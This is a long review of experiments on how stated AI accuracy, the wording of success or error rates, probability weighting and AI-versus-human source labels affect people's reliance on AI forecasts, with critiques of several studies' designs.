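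Most people don't know how accurate their own forecasts are. To find out, they would have to write down many forecasts and check them later. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) describes earlier work by Green and colleagues in which people could not evaluate their own accuracy at assessing risks, including the risks of lending.

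It also helps to know how well a simple rule would do. If a share rises in 60% of months, someone who always forecasts a rise will be right 60% of the time, so an AI that is 62% accurate adds very little. For prices, the simple rule is to submit the last price on the graph. That might beat an average error of 4.9% in a calm market but not in a turbulent one.

### Making the figure easier to understand

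Stated accuracy may also have a weak effect because people don't have a clear idea of what a figure such as 75% means. He et al. tested this with a loan approval task in which participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The study compared people who had no information about the AI's accuracy with people who knew it was 75%, and examined whether an analogy made the figure more useful. Such an analogy might compare the AI to a weather forecast that is right about as often.

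Earlier research gave some reason to expect analogies to work. He and colleagues cite research by Galesic and colleagues in which familiar comparisons, such as the protection a car alarm gives against theft, helped people solve medical problems. The comparisons helped people who were good with numbers on difficult problems and people who were less good with numbers on easy ones. Less familiar comparisons had done worse. When Barilli and colleagues compared medical risks to drawing a red ball from a jar, people rated risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 900 as lower but became no better at telling them apart.

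In the loan task, analogies had no significant effect on how people relied on the AI, even among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Analogies that people understood did slightly raise the trust they reported. Each of the 281 participants saw at most one kind of analogy. Some might have distrusted or not known its subject, so the researchers ran a second study in which 248 people each saw analogies from several subjects, and the result was the same. In a follow-up, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) again found no measurable benefit, although participants' comments gave the researchers some hope that well-made analogies could help.

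He and colleagues conclude that people probably followed the AI too little because they overestimated their own ability. This would fit the Osaka results, where the students' view of their own ability mattered a great deal. However, He and colleagues inferred this mainly by ruling out poor understanding of the figure, and they leave a direct test to later research.

Their measure may also have made it hard for any explanation of the accuracy figure to succeed. They count reliance as appropriate when people follow the AI when it is right and trust themselves when it is wrong, but people who know only the AI's overall accuracy cannot tell which answers are wrong.

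Some systems also give each answer a confidence score, which is the AI's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. He and colleagues report that in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high. But in the study by Green and colleagues, confidence scores did not make people's decisions more accurate.

### How large the figure has to be

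Another limitation of the Osaka experiment is that the good and bad algorithms made different forecasts, so students may have reacted partly to the forecasts themselves. If the bad algorithm predicted that a steady share would fall by a third, a student could reject that forecast without thinking about the 18.4%.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied the stated accuracy while keeping the advice the same. They built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a test set of 500 cases, then used 40 other cases on which all four models made the same predictions. This meant they could truthfully give people any of the four figures. The method meets economists' standard of no deception and would work for financial forecasts too.

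The 1,994 participants, all in the United States, read about one person's preferences and impressions of a speed-dating partner, then predicted whether that person wanted to see the partner again. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy. The others saw one of the four accuracy figures in the instructions and again with every prediction.

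People followed the model more when they were told its accuracy was high. In figures summarised by He and colleagues, people who were given no accuracy figure ended up agreeing with the model about 75% of the time, and they switched to the model's answer in 30% of the cases where they had first disagreed with it. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, but stating 90% or 95% raised final agreement to about 80%.

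The rise from 75% to 80% looks small partly because it includes cases in which people agreed with the model from the start. If people gave way in 30% of disagreements and their final answers agreed with the model 75% of the time, they must have initially disagreed in about 36% of cases. Everyone saw the same cases, so initial disagreement should have been about as common in every group. To reach 80% agreement, people must then have given way in about 44% of disagreements. Seeing the high accuracy figures therefore made people about 1.5 times as likely to give way. They still kept their own answer in most disagreements, even though they knew the model was right at least 90% of the time.

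Halfway through, after 20 predictions, participants learned how many they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. The stated accuracy had less effect after that. Yin and colleagues do not report that the effect disappeared, although He and colleagues describe it as cancelled out.

In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied how well the model did in the first half. The model's stated accuracy still affected how much people trusted it if they saw it get every prediction right, but had almost no effect from then on if they saw it score only 55%. In a third experiment, observed accuracy changed people's trust regardless of the stated accuracy.

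After the halfway feedback, individual participants seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better. But if the model had done much worse than its stated accuracy, they did not trust it more even when it had beaten them, perhaps because they felt misled. This is weaker evidence than the main results because the analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after collecting the data. It does agree with the result in Osaka, where students responded to the algorithm's stated error much more once they knew their own.

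Paying participants a bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference. Some received ten cents for each correct final answer on top of a flat $1.50, and the others received only the flat payment. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes might matter.

### Giving or withholding the figure

Telling people that the AI was 60% or 70% accurate had no effect, which suggests that they already assume roughly that accuracy when they have no figure. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, because they asked people what they believed about the AI's accuracy. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, which here means the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.

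The 377 participants, all living in the United States, looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could change their estimate. The AI's predictions were correct 76% of the time.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, received no information about the AI. The others were told that it was right about 76% of the time, which was better than most people but worse than the best, and that a leading team of researchers had developed the underlying method. With each recommendation, they also saw how often the AI was right about people over 21 (83%) and people under 21 (70%).

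This information improved individual guesses of the AI's accuracy but barely changed the average guess. People who had received it were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for people who had not. At the end, the average guess was 68% with the information and 67% without it, because the information reduced both overestimates and underestimates. Both groups still underestimated the AI's accuracy on average.

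The two groups also changed their estimates similarly, and their final answers were about equally accurate. If an estimate above 50% counts as answering "over 21", participants overall were right 62% of the time before seeing the AI's recommendation and 66% afterwards. They would have been right 76% of the time if they had adopted every recommendation. The AI was more accurate than the final answers of 91% of participants.

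Participants who knew how often the AI was right about people over 21, and how often it was right about everyone else, could have calculated how far to change their minds. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of people who were over 21 and for 30% of people who were not, so this recommendation is about 2.8 times as likely if the person is over 21. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a participant who first saw a 45% chance that the person was over 21 should go up to about 69%, and one who started at 2.5% should go up to only about 7%. This assumes that, within each age group, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's own.

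Participants who were unsure had the best reason to use the AI's recommendation, but they made little use of it. Those who started between 40% and 50% raised their estimates by only about 8 percentage points, while those who started at 10% or lower went from an average of 2.5% to 32%. This happened whether or not participants were told how accurate the AI was. Perhaps those who started low were much less sure than their answers suggested, and reconsidered when the AI disagreed.

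Telling participants that the AI was better than most humans did not help, even though they could have inferred that it was probably better than they were. They may have assumed they were among the exceptions, which would fit the explanation He and colleagues favour. In fact, the AI was more accurate than the initial estimates of 98% of participants.

The experiment used only one level of accuracy, which was close to what people already assumed. If the AI had been right 95% or 55% of the time, telling people so could have changed their beliefs more. The result therefore doesn't show that stating accuracy is pointless. An experimenter who wants to detect an effect should first ask a few people how accurate they expect the AI to be, then choose figures far from their answers.

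### Treating 90% as if it were 81%

People can also believe a stated accuracy without fully acting on it. Psychologists and economists have found that people often treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, a pattern called probability weighting. Someone who does this would treat an AI with 90% accuracy as less reliable than that, and one with 10% accuracy as more reliable.

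Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) ran two experiments, the first on the wording of accuracy figures. In the second, they asked 20 graduate students to value 165 gambles, 15 at each of eleven levels of stated AI accuracy. For each gamble they obtained a certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds as good as the gamble.

Suppose an AI's forecasts are right 90% of the time, and following one pays $100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Following a forecast pays $90 on average. If someone finds this gamble as good as a sure $81, their certainty equivalent is $81. The simplest interpretation is that they treat the 90% as if it were 81%.

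However, a person who doesn't distort probabilities could give the same answer. Suppose the value of money to someone grows with its square root, so $100 has a value of 10 to them and $81 has a value of 9. A 90% chance of $100 then has a value of 9, so this person's certainty equivalent is also $81. They accept less than $90 because each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before.

A single answer can't separate these explanations, so researchers need many gambles with different payments and probabilities. The usual model of a gamble with two possible payments is:

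value of the certainty equivalent = W(p) × value of the higher payment + (1 − W(p)) × value of the lower payment

Here p is the probability of the higher payment and W(p) is the weight the person gives it. Researchers choose one formula for the value of money and another for W(p), then search for the parameter values that bring the predicted certainty equivalents closest to the ones people gave.

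For the weights, Kamada and colleagues used this formula:

W(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

When γ (gamma) is 1, W(p) equals p and there is no distortion. Kamada and colleagues estimated γ at 0.751. With that value, W(p) is about 0.81 for an accuracy of 90%, 0.47 for 50% and 0.16 for 10%. To calculate the figure for 90%, 0.9 and 0.1 are each raised to the power of 0.751, giving 0.924 and 0.177, which add up to 1.101. Raising this sum to the power of 1 ÷ 0.751 gives 1.137, and 0.924 ÷ 1.137 is about 0.81.

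This moderate distortion could change decisions. A person with these weights who values every dollar equally would take a sure $85 over a 90% chance of $100, even though the gamble pays $90 on average. An experimenter who saw only that the person refused the gamble might think they distrusted the AI.

The formula also implies that a similar gain in accuracy influences these students more when the AI is already very accurate. Going from 50% to 60% raises the weight by 0.07, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by 0.15.

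### Whether stating accuracy reduces the distortion

Kamada and colleagues also claim that stating an AI's accuracy reduces the distortion. They compare their result with *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed data from an earlier study of software that offers suggestions or corrects what users enter. Users relied too much on bad assistance and too little on good assistance, as probability weighting predicts. Kamada and colleagues report that γ was 0.35 in that study and that users were not told the accuracy. Their own γ of 0.751 is much closer to 1, which they attribute to stating the accuracy.

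The comparison can't support this conclusion, because the studies differed in their tasks and participants as well as in the stated accuracy. One group valued gambles, and the other decided whether to use help from a computer interface. Kamada and colleagues had no group that valued the same gambles without a stated accuracy, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

If Cockburn and colleagues' users had no accuracy figure, the two values of γ may not measure the same thing. People who have to estimate the accuracy themselves can get it wrong. Someone who thinks a 90% accurate tool is right only 70% of the time might use it too little, and the formula would count this as probability weighting. Giving people the correct figure would fix this mistake without changing how they treat probabilities they know.

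There is also a problem with using γ to compare the studies. A lower γ makes the curve flatter, so that people respond less to differences in accuracy, but in this formula it also lowers much of the curve:

| Stated accuracy | Weight if γ = 0.751 | Weight if γ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.60 |

With a γ of 0.35, a person would treat 90% accuracy as about 36%. If they valued every dollar equally, they would take a sure $40 over a 90% chance of $100. That seems more like strong pessimism than confusion about probabilities. At 10% accuracy, the two curves are almost the same, so the higher γ would not stop people from overvaluing a very inaccurate AI.

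Other formulas keep these two features apart. A tutorial by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development uses one parameter for how sensitive people are to changes in probability and another, δ (delta), for the height of the curve. A common formula of this type is:

W(p) = δp^γ ÷ [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

If δ is 1, a probability of 50% always has a weight of 0.5. A γ of 0.35 then gives 90% a weight of 0.68 and 10% a weight of 0.32. Because a γ of 0.35 describes quite different people depending on the formula, researchers can only compare values of γ that come from the same formula.

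Ordinary gambles would be a better comparison, because people who put a value on them also know the probabilities. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman, who proposed the formula that Kamada and colleagues used, estimated γ at 0.61 for gains, which gives a 90% probability a weight of 0.71. The students' weight of 0.81 is closer to 0.90, but this might be because they were graduate students, or because an estimate from 20 people is imprecise.

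To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign people either to be told how accurate an AI is or to learn it by watching the AI make forecasts, and then have everyone value the same gambles. They should also ask people how accurate they think the AI is, to separate wrong beliefs from probability weighting. Kovach and colleagues randomly assigned accuracy information and asked about beliefs, but their participants estimated ages rather than valuing gambles. The information brought people's beliefs about the AI somewhat closer to the truth but did not make their final answers significantly more accurate.

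## Wording the same accuracy as success or as error

An AI that is correct 80% of the time is incorrect 20% of the time. Describing the same facts in different words, which psychologists call framing, can change people's answers even when their options stay the same. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a 1988 experiment by Levin and colleagues in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when told it had a 50% success rate than when told it had a 50% failure rate. If stated accuracy works in the same way, two experiments on the same AI could reach different conclusions because one gave its success rate and the other its error rate.

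### Lotteries rewritten as AI forecasts

Kamada and colleagues studied this in the first of their two experiments. They recruited 91 U.S. crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online. The workers made 24 choices between investments described as following an AI, and their pay did not depend on what they chose.

The researchers adapted the choices from lottery questions that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky used the answers to develop prospect theory, an account of how people choose when they don't know what will happen. One question offers "An 80% chance of 4,000 (20% chance of 0)" or a guaranteed 3,000. People tend to take the guaranteed sum, although the gamble pays 3,200 on average. When the amounts are losses, people tend to risk an 80% chance of losing 4,000 rather than accept a certain loss of 3,000. An experimenter can turn such a lottery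 into a question about AI by replacing the chance of winning with the AI's stated accuracy, so that the investment pays 4,000 if the AI's forecast is correct.

On 12 of 13 items, the workers' choices matched earlier results with ordinary lotteries. This suggests that people treat an AI's stated accuracy much as they treat the odds of a lottery, at least when the question is otherwise the same. However, the earlier results came from other people in other studies, and with 91 workers, small differences between AI and lotteries could easily go unnoticed. A group answering the original lottery questions alongside the AI versions would have been a better test.

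Some of the lottery results are also a poor benchmark for the AI version. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. With the countries combined, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to support their theory replicated. But on one question that Kamada and colleagues adapted, a 20% chance of 4,000 against a 25% chance of 3,000, 51% chose the 20% chance, compared with 65% in 1979. Participants recruited through a paid online platform slightly favored the 25% chance. If people have no clear preference in the lottery, it is hard to say what a match with the AI version would mean.

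Small changes to the items matter too. Ruggeri and colleagues discarded some answers to two questions because early versions of the survey were flawed. Their published list of items probably contains an error too. One loss question should offer a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 2,000, but the word "losing" is missing before the second amount. Read literally, the option loses 500 on average instead of 1,500, which makes it far better than the alternative. The researchers also scaled the amounts to local incomes and roughly doubled them for Americans. Anyone adapting these questions should check every amount, percentage and sign against the 1979 originals before treating a different answer as an effect of AI.

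### What changed when "correct" became "incorrect"

In ten pairs of questions in the AI experiment, the two questions differed only in whether they gave the percentage of correct or incorrect forecasts. The example below uses the 20% and 25% chances from the lottery above. The loss version assumes that the investor loses money when the AI is wrong.

| Version | Investment A | Investment B | Larger percentage shown |
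|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, "correct" | AI correct 20%, gain 4,000 if correct | AI correct 25%, gain 3,000 if correct | B |
| Gain, "incorrect" | AI incorrect 80%, gain 4,000 if correct | AI incorrect 75%, gain 3,000 if correct | A |
| Loss, "correct" | AI correct 80%, lose 4,000 if incorrect | AI correct 75%, lose 3,000 if incorrect | A |
| Loss, "incorrect" | AI incorrect 20%, lose 4,000 if incorrect | AI incorrect 25%, lose 3,000 if incorrect | B |

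The wording made a statistically significant difference in four of the ten pairs (p = .003, p < .001, p = .006 and p < .001). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect.

If the wording had no effect and the ten tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 40%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to .005. Three of the four results pass, and the one at .006 narrowly fails. Holm's method controls the same risk but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05 ÷ 10, the next with .05 ÷ 9, and so on. The fourth smallest has to be below .05 ÷ 7, or about .007, so all four results pass. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

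Kamada and colleagues argue that answers to the gain questions shifted because the "incorrect" wording drew people towards the high payoff. They attribute the shift in the loss questions to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

The idea about gains has some support. Ruggeri and colleagues note that people find the difference between 1% and 2% more meaningful than that between 51% and 52%. Similarly, 20% and 25% may look further apart than 80% and 75%. If the "incorrect" wording makes two AIs seem about equally accurate, people have more reason to choose by payoff.

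Loss aversion is a less convincing explanation. In most of the original loss questions, both options involve only losses. If someone feels losses twice as strongly as gains, both options seem twice as bad, and the better one is still better. People might instead be trying to avoid the largest possible loss, which is different from loss aversion, but we would still need to explain why the word "incorrect" triggers this.

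### A simpler explanation

In all four pairs, the "incorrect" wording moved people towards the option that showed the larger percentage. People who read quickly and missed the "in" in "incorrect" might produce the same result. In the gain example, they would think they were choosing between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 75% chance of 3,000, and would take the 4,000. Others might read the word correctly but still prefer the larger percentage, since a high percentage usually means something good.

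Misreading the question could change the result even if most participants understood it. Suppose half of those who understand the question choose investment A. If a fifth of participants misread the "incorrect" version and all of them choose A, the share choosing A rises from 50% to 60%.

The example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. A gain question involves a tradeoff only if the option with the higher payoff is less likely to pay. That option then always has the higher error rate, so the "incorrect" wording pairs the higher payoff with the larger percentage. A person who wants the higher payoff and a person who misreads the percentage will choose the same investment.

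An experimenter could test whether people are drawn to high payoffs or are mistaking error rates for success rates by asking a question with an obvious right answer. Suppose one investment pays 3,100 and depends on an AI that is incorrect 20% of the time, while another pays 3,000 and depends on an AI that is incorrect 80% of the time. The first is better on both counts, so attraction to high payoffs can't explain choosing the second. Someone who mistakes the error rates for success rates probably would choose it. It would also help to ask participants, after a few of the choices, how many of the AI's next 100 forecasts they expect to be right.

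The six pairs without a significant shift are weak evidence against misreading, because people who misread one question would presumably misread others. However, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. If we treat the answers to the two wordings as coming from separate groups of 91, a shift away from an even split has to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant, so the experiment would usually miss the 10-point shift in the example. For now, misreading explains the four shifts at least as well as the researchers' account does, and with fewer assumptions.

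Misreading can't explain every effect of wording, though. In the experiment by Levin and colleagues, the treatment was described as having either a 50% success rate or a 50% failure rate. Someone who missed the word "failure" would have seen the same number and had no reason to rate the treatment lower. Researchers could run the same test on forecasts with an AI that is correct half the time, although few people would want to follow it.

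### One AI, described in two ways

Most other experiments on this question describe a single AI or decision aid and record whether people accept its advice. *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) summarises two of them. In one, Septiari and Goedono (2019) found that people were more likely to accept a decision aid's recommendations when told it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than when told it was incorrect in 2 out of 10.

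In the other experiment, Kim and Song (2020) had people solve a problem with an AI described as having either "80% accuracy" or a "20% error rate", or gave them no figure. Reviewers disagree about the result. According to Hunsicker and colleagues, people accepted more of the AI's advice under the positive wording. Vicente and Matute, who cite the same experiment and a later one by Kim and Song, write that the wording made no difference. In both accounts, acceptance was highest when people had no figure. Perhaps people without a figure assumed that the AI was more than 80% accurate, or perhaps seeing any figure reminded the others that it could be wrong. It would be unwise to count this work as evidence for or against an effect of wording without checking the original data.

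Vicente and Matute ran their own experiment with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided from the proportion of dark and light cells whether each patient had a disease. They classified 60 samples with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Before they started, 64 people learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 learned that 80% were correct, and 59 received no figure. The AI's mistakes were all false alarms for some participants and all missed cases of the disease for others.

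People who had read about the error rate followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations than those who had read about its accuracy. They were also less likely to pick up its bias and repeat the same kind of mistake when they later worked without the AI. Overlooking the word "wrong" could have contributed here as well, because people who thought the AI was right only 20% of the time would have had little reason to trust it. But in a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced the bias that people picked up, and that warning did not depend on a percentage they could misread.

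A third experiment added a group that worked without the AI. The warning gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than that group.

These results may not apply to financial forecasts. The tissue images contained the information people needed to catch the AI's mistakes, so becoming more sceptical could improve their decisions. A share-price graph may contain nothing that shows whether a particular forecast is wrong. Greater scepticism about an 80% accurate AI would then mostly make people reject correct forecasts, so telling them its error rate could cost them money.

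### Choosing which AI to use

Wording might also influence people who choose an AI system for others to use. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people to choose between more accurate systems and ones whose workings were easier to understand. The settings were finance, medicine, hiring and law. Some participants saw the systems' accuracy rates and others saw their error rates.

The wording affected how trustworthy people found the systems and how much they trusted them, but it had no significant effect on which system they chose. Wording can apparently make all the systems seem better or worse without changing which one people prefer.

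If many people had mistaken error rates for accuracy rates, the less accurate system would have looked more accurate, and choices should have shifted towards it. There was no detectable shift. Perhaps "error rate" is harder to misread than "incorrect", which differs from its opposite by only two letters. People also made just one choice about the systems, while Kamada and colleagues' participants answered 24 similar questions.

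### Precise numbers

The number of digits can also matter. *When do you trust AI?* (2021), a marketing article reporting five studies, finds that people evaluated information from an AI more favourably, and were more willing to act on it, when its numbers were precise. Greater trust appeared to explain at least part of this effect.

The studies concerned consumer decisions, but the effect might also apply to forecasts of share prices. An AI that forecasts a price of 112.47 may seem to have calculated more carefully than one that forecasts 112. If its forecasts are typically off by 5%, the extra digits add almost no information. An experimenter who compares two AIs should therefore give their forecasts and their stated accuracy to the same number of decimal places. Otherwise, an AI with "87.3%" accuracy could have an advantage over one with "90%" just because its figure looks more precise.

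### Good news and bad news

People may also judge a forecast by whether they like what it predicts. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played a simulated investment game. They then read invented predictions about their future investments, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, and rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each one seemed. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received favourable predictions, and the other half received unfavourable ones.

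People rated the unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity on a seven-point scale. For women with a bachelor's degree, the study's baseline group, this would lower the rating of an AI prediction from about 5.1 to 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. The drop did not differ significantly between the three sources, so there is no sign that people discount bad news more when it comes from an AI.

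This changed what was predicted, unlike rewording "80% correct" as "20% incorrect". The lower ratings may reflect a preference for good news, but someone who had just done well in the investment game could also reasonably doubt a prediction that they would do badly.

Lee and colleagues also found that people who believed the AI's predictions were more likely to believe the astrological ones. They interpret this as a sign that belief in AI has something in common with superstition. In support of this, people with stronger paranormal beliefs rated the AI's predictions higher, while a more analytical thinking style made no significant difference to how valid the predictions seemed. But part of the correlation may come from the design, because each person received either good news from all three sources or bad news from all three, and the researchers do not list this among the factors they controlled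 for when calculating it. Some people also tend to rate everything highly, which could contribute to the correlation.

Participants didn't have to decide whether to follow the investment predictions, so the experiment measured belief rather than reliance. They also had no forecast of their own to give up. Experimenters could look for a similar effect in a price-forecasting task by telling participants that they already own the share and checking whether they follow forecasts of a rise more closely than equally accurate forecasts of a fall.

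### Giving both rates

The evidence does not show that one wording leads to better financial decisions. Seeing an error rate instead of a success rate seems to make people more cautious about a single AI in some tasks, but whether caution helps depends on how accurate the AI is and whether people can spot its mistakes. Unless wording is the subject of the experiment, it is sensible to state both rates, as in "Out of 100 forecasts, this AI gets 80 right and 20 wrong." This makes it harder to mistake one rate for the other. The experimenter can also put "right" first for half of the participants and "wrong" first for the rest, then check whether the order changed how closely participants followed the forecasts.

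## Saying whether the forecast comes from AI or a person

To test whether people respond differently to forecasts from an AI and from a person, experimenters show everyone the same forecast and change only the source they name. Suppose participants expect a share price of 110 and then see a forecast of 120. If those told it came from an analyst raise their estimate to 116 on average, and those told it came from an AI raise theirs to 114, the label probably caused the difference, provided that the experimenters assigned it at random and the groups are large.

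Such a difference may arise because people expect an analyst to be more accurate, rather than because they dislike AI. It makes sense to move further towards a forecaster with smaller errors. Experimenters can separate dislike from doubts about accuracy by giving both sources the same stated accuracy.

Presenting the same forecast as either a person's or an AI's is hard to reconcile with economists' rule against deception, because it can't have come both from a person alone and from an AI alone. An experimenter could collect forecasts from a person and an AI and use only those on which they agree, so that both labels are true.

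### Two early results

In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (2009), Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues tested how the stated source of a share-price forecast affected its influence. In their first study, two groups received the same forecasts, each with a single price and a range. One group thought the forecasts came from a human expert, and the other thought they came from a statistical method. The forecasts influenced people less when they were labelled as statistical.

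Ten years later, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. In six experiments, members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. They estimated a quantity from an image, predicted how popular songs would be and predicted whether people would be attracted to each other. People preferred the algorithm whether they saw the two sources side by side or only one.

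The difference in tasks does not explain the opposite results very well. If people rejected algorithms on subjects that seem to need human judgement and accepted them on subjects that seem mathematical, they should have rejected the algorithm's forecasts of romantic attraction and accepted its forecasts of share prices.

A more promising explanation is that the studies compared algorithms with different kinds of people. Önkal and colleagues compared a statistical method with an expert, while Logg and colleagues report an advantage for algorithms over "a person". Calling someone an expert makes their advice more influential, even in studies without an algorithm. In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, people gave an average weight of 48% to advice from advisors described as good and 37% to advice from those described neutrally. If people moved 42% of the way towards an algorithm's forecast,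 an experimenter would find algorithm aversion when comparing it with an expert and algorithm appreciation when comparing it with an unspecified person, even though people's opinion of the algorithm was the same in both cases.

Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. People face this same choice between the algorithm's estimate and their own in a take-it-or-leave-it forecasting task. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on the algorithm's advice than the public did, and their answers were less accurate as a result.

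### A bank's forecast under three names

For *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) recruited 1,800 Americans in late August 2024, all with experience of investing in shares or exchange-traded funds. Participants forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next 12 months, read a forecast of 5%, and then forecast the return again.

The researchers adapted the text from a November 2023 market outlook by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. One group read that the bank's analysts had made the forecast. A second group read that the analysts had used advanced AI tools, and a third read that an advanced AI model had made the forecast. To make sure the AI label was plausible, the researchers checked that ChatGPT could produce a similar forecast.

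They measured reliance with a regression similar to the one that gives a pooled weight of advice. The slope is how much further people moved for each extra percentage point between their first forecast and the 5% forecast they were shown. It was 0.52 when that forecast was attributed to analysts, 0.50 for AI alone and 0.47 for analysts with AI. For someone who started five points away, the difference between the highest and lowest slopes changes the expected return they settle on by less than 0.3 percentage points.

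The slope for the AI alone did not differ significantly from the slope for the analysts (p = .34). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 below the analysts' slope to 0.03 above it, so the AI label may have reduced people's response by up to about a sixth, or slightly increased it. Adding AI to the analysts lowered the slope significantly (p = .04), but the effect was no longer significant at the 5% level once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics (p between .055 and .07).

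A slope of 0.52 may exaggerate how much people responded to any of the forecasts. Someone who carelessly enters 20% the first time will probably enter a lower number the second time even without advice, which looks like movement towards 5%. Everyone in the experiment received a forecast, so we can't subtract the movement that would have happened anyway. But that movement should be about equally common under all three labels, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

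Participants also rated the forecast's credibility from 1 to 7. The average ratings were about 4.4 for the analysts, 4.3 for the analysts with AI and 4.1 for the AI alone. The gap between the analysts and the AI alone is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .001), but the label explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

Stradi and Verdickt argue that people respond less to AI forecasts because they find them less credible. The results do not fit this explanation well, because the AI alone had the lowest credibility but analysts with AI had the least influence. In *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), a University of Auckland press release about the research, Verdickt says investors most readily believe human analysts, followed by analysts who use AI. That is the order of the credibility ratings, but a reader could easily assume that the sources' influence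 on people's forecasts followed the same order.

In a second experiment, with 600 new participants, the researchers named ChatGPT instead of "an advanced AI model". The slope was 0.55 for the analysts and 0.45 for ChatGPT alone, but the difference was again not significant (p = .09). Combining both experiments, weighted by their precision, gives a slope about 0.04 lower for AI alone than for analysts alone, which could still be due to chance. The slope for analysts with AI is about 0.06 lower than for analysts alone, which is probably not due to chance (p ≈ .02).

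People responded less to analysts with AI than to AI alone, but the two results are too close to rank with any confidence. Comparing analysts with and without AI is the fairer test of what AI adds, because both labels name Goldman Sachs. The label for AI alone leaves out both the analysts and the bank, so a weaker response to it may reflect the loss of the bank's reputation more than the absence of human analysts. A label such as "Goldman Sachs's AI model" would have avoided this problem.

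In a third experiment, another 600 people read the forecast and gave their own before learning who had supposedly made the one they read. Those who learned that it came from an AI rated it about 0.3 points less credible than those who learned that it came from the analysts. They had already read and used the forecast by then, so the lower rating can't have come from reading it less carefully.

### Men and women, Democrats and others

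The small average differences hide larger ones between groups of people. This table shows the slopes that follow from the regressions in the first experiment:

| Participants | Analysts | Analysts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Men | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Women | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Democrats | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Everyone except Democrats | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
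| AI literacy score of 2 out of 5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AI literacy score of 5 out of 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Women in the sample responded more than men to every version of the forecast. Men responded less to the AI than to the analysts, while women responded slightly more to the AI. An experiment with mostly male participants could therefore show algorithm aversion when one with mostly female participants would not.

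Participants who weren't Democrats responded less to a forecast when AI was involved, while Democrats responded at least as much. This difference between the groups was weaker when Stradi and Verdickt analysed gender, party and AI literacy together. In that analysis, it was no longer significant for people's own return forecasts when the forecast they saw came from AI alone.

The researchers measured AI literacy with five questions about where people come across AI in everyday life. They conclude that people with higher scores were more likely to move towards AI forecasts, but their regression shows this only relative to the analysts' forecast. People who answered all five questions correctly moved about as far whichever label the forecast had. People who scored 2 moved further than these top scorers towards all three forecasts, including the AI's, and especially towards the analysts'. People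 who know more about AI seem to treat the sources more alike and to move less towards any of them.

These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, because researchers can assign labels at random but not gender, party or knowledge. For example, the women in the sample were older than the men and scored lower on AI literacy. With several groups and several AI labels to compare, some differences will also look significant by chance.

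### Naming the method

An AI label can also include a description of how the AI works. In a fourth experiment, Stradi and Verdickt gave 600 people the 5% forecast from an AI model and varied one sentence about the model's method. The paper's first draft, dated 10 September 2024, doesn't include this experiment, which they ran the next day, but the draft of 15 September does.

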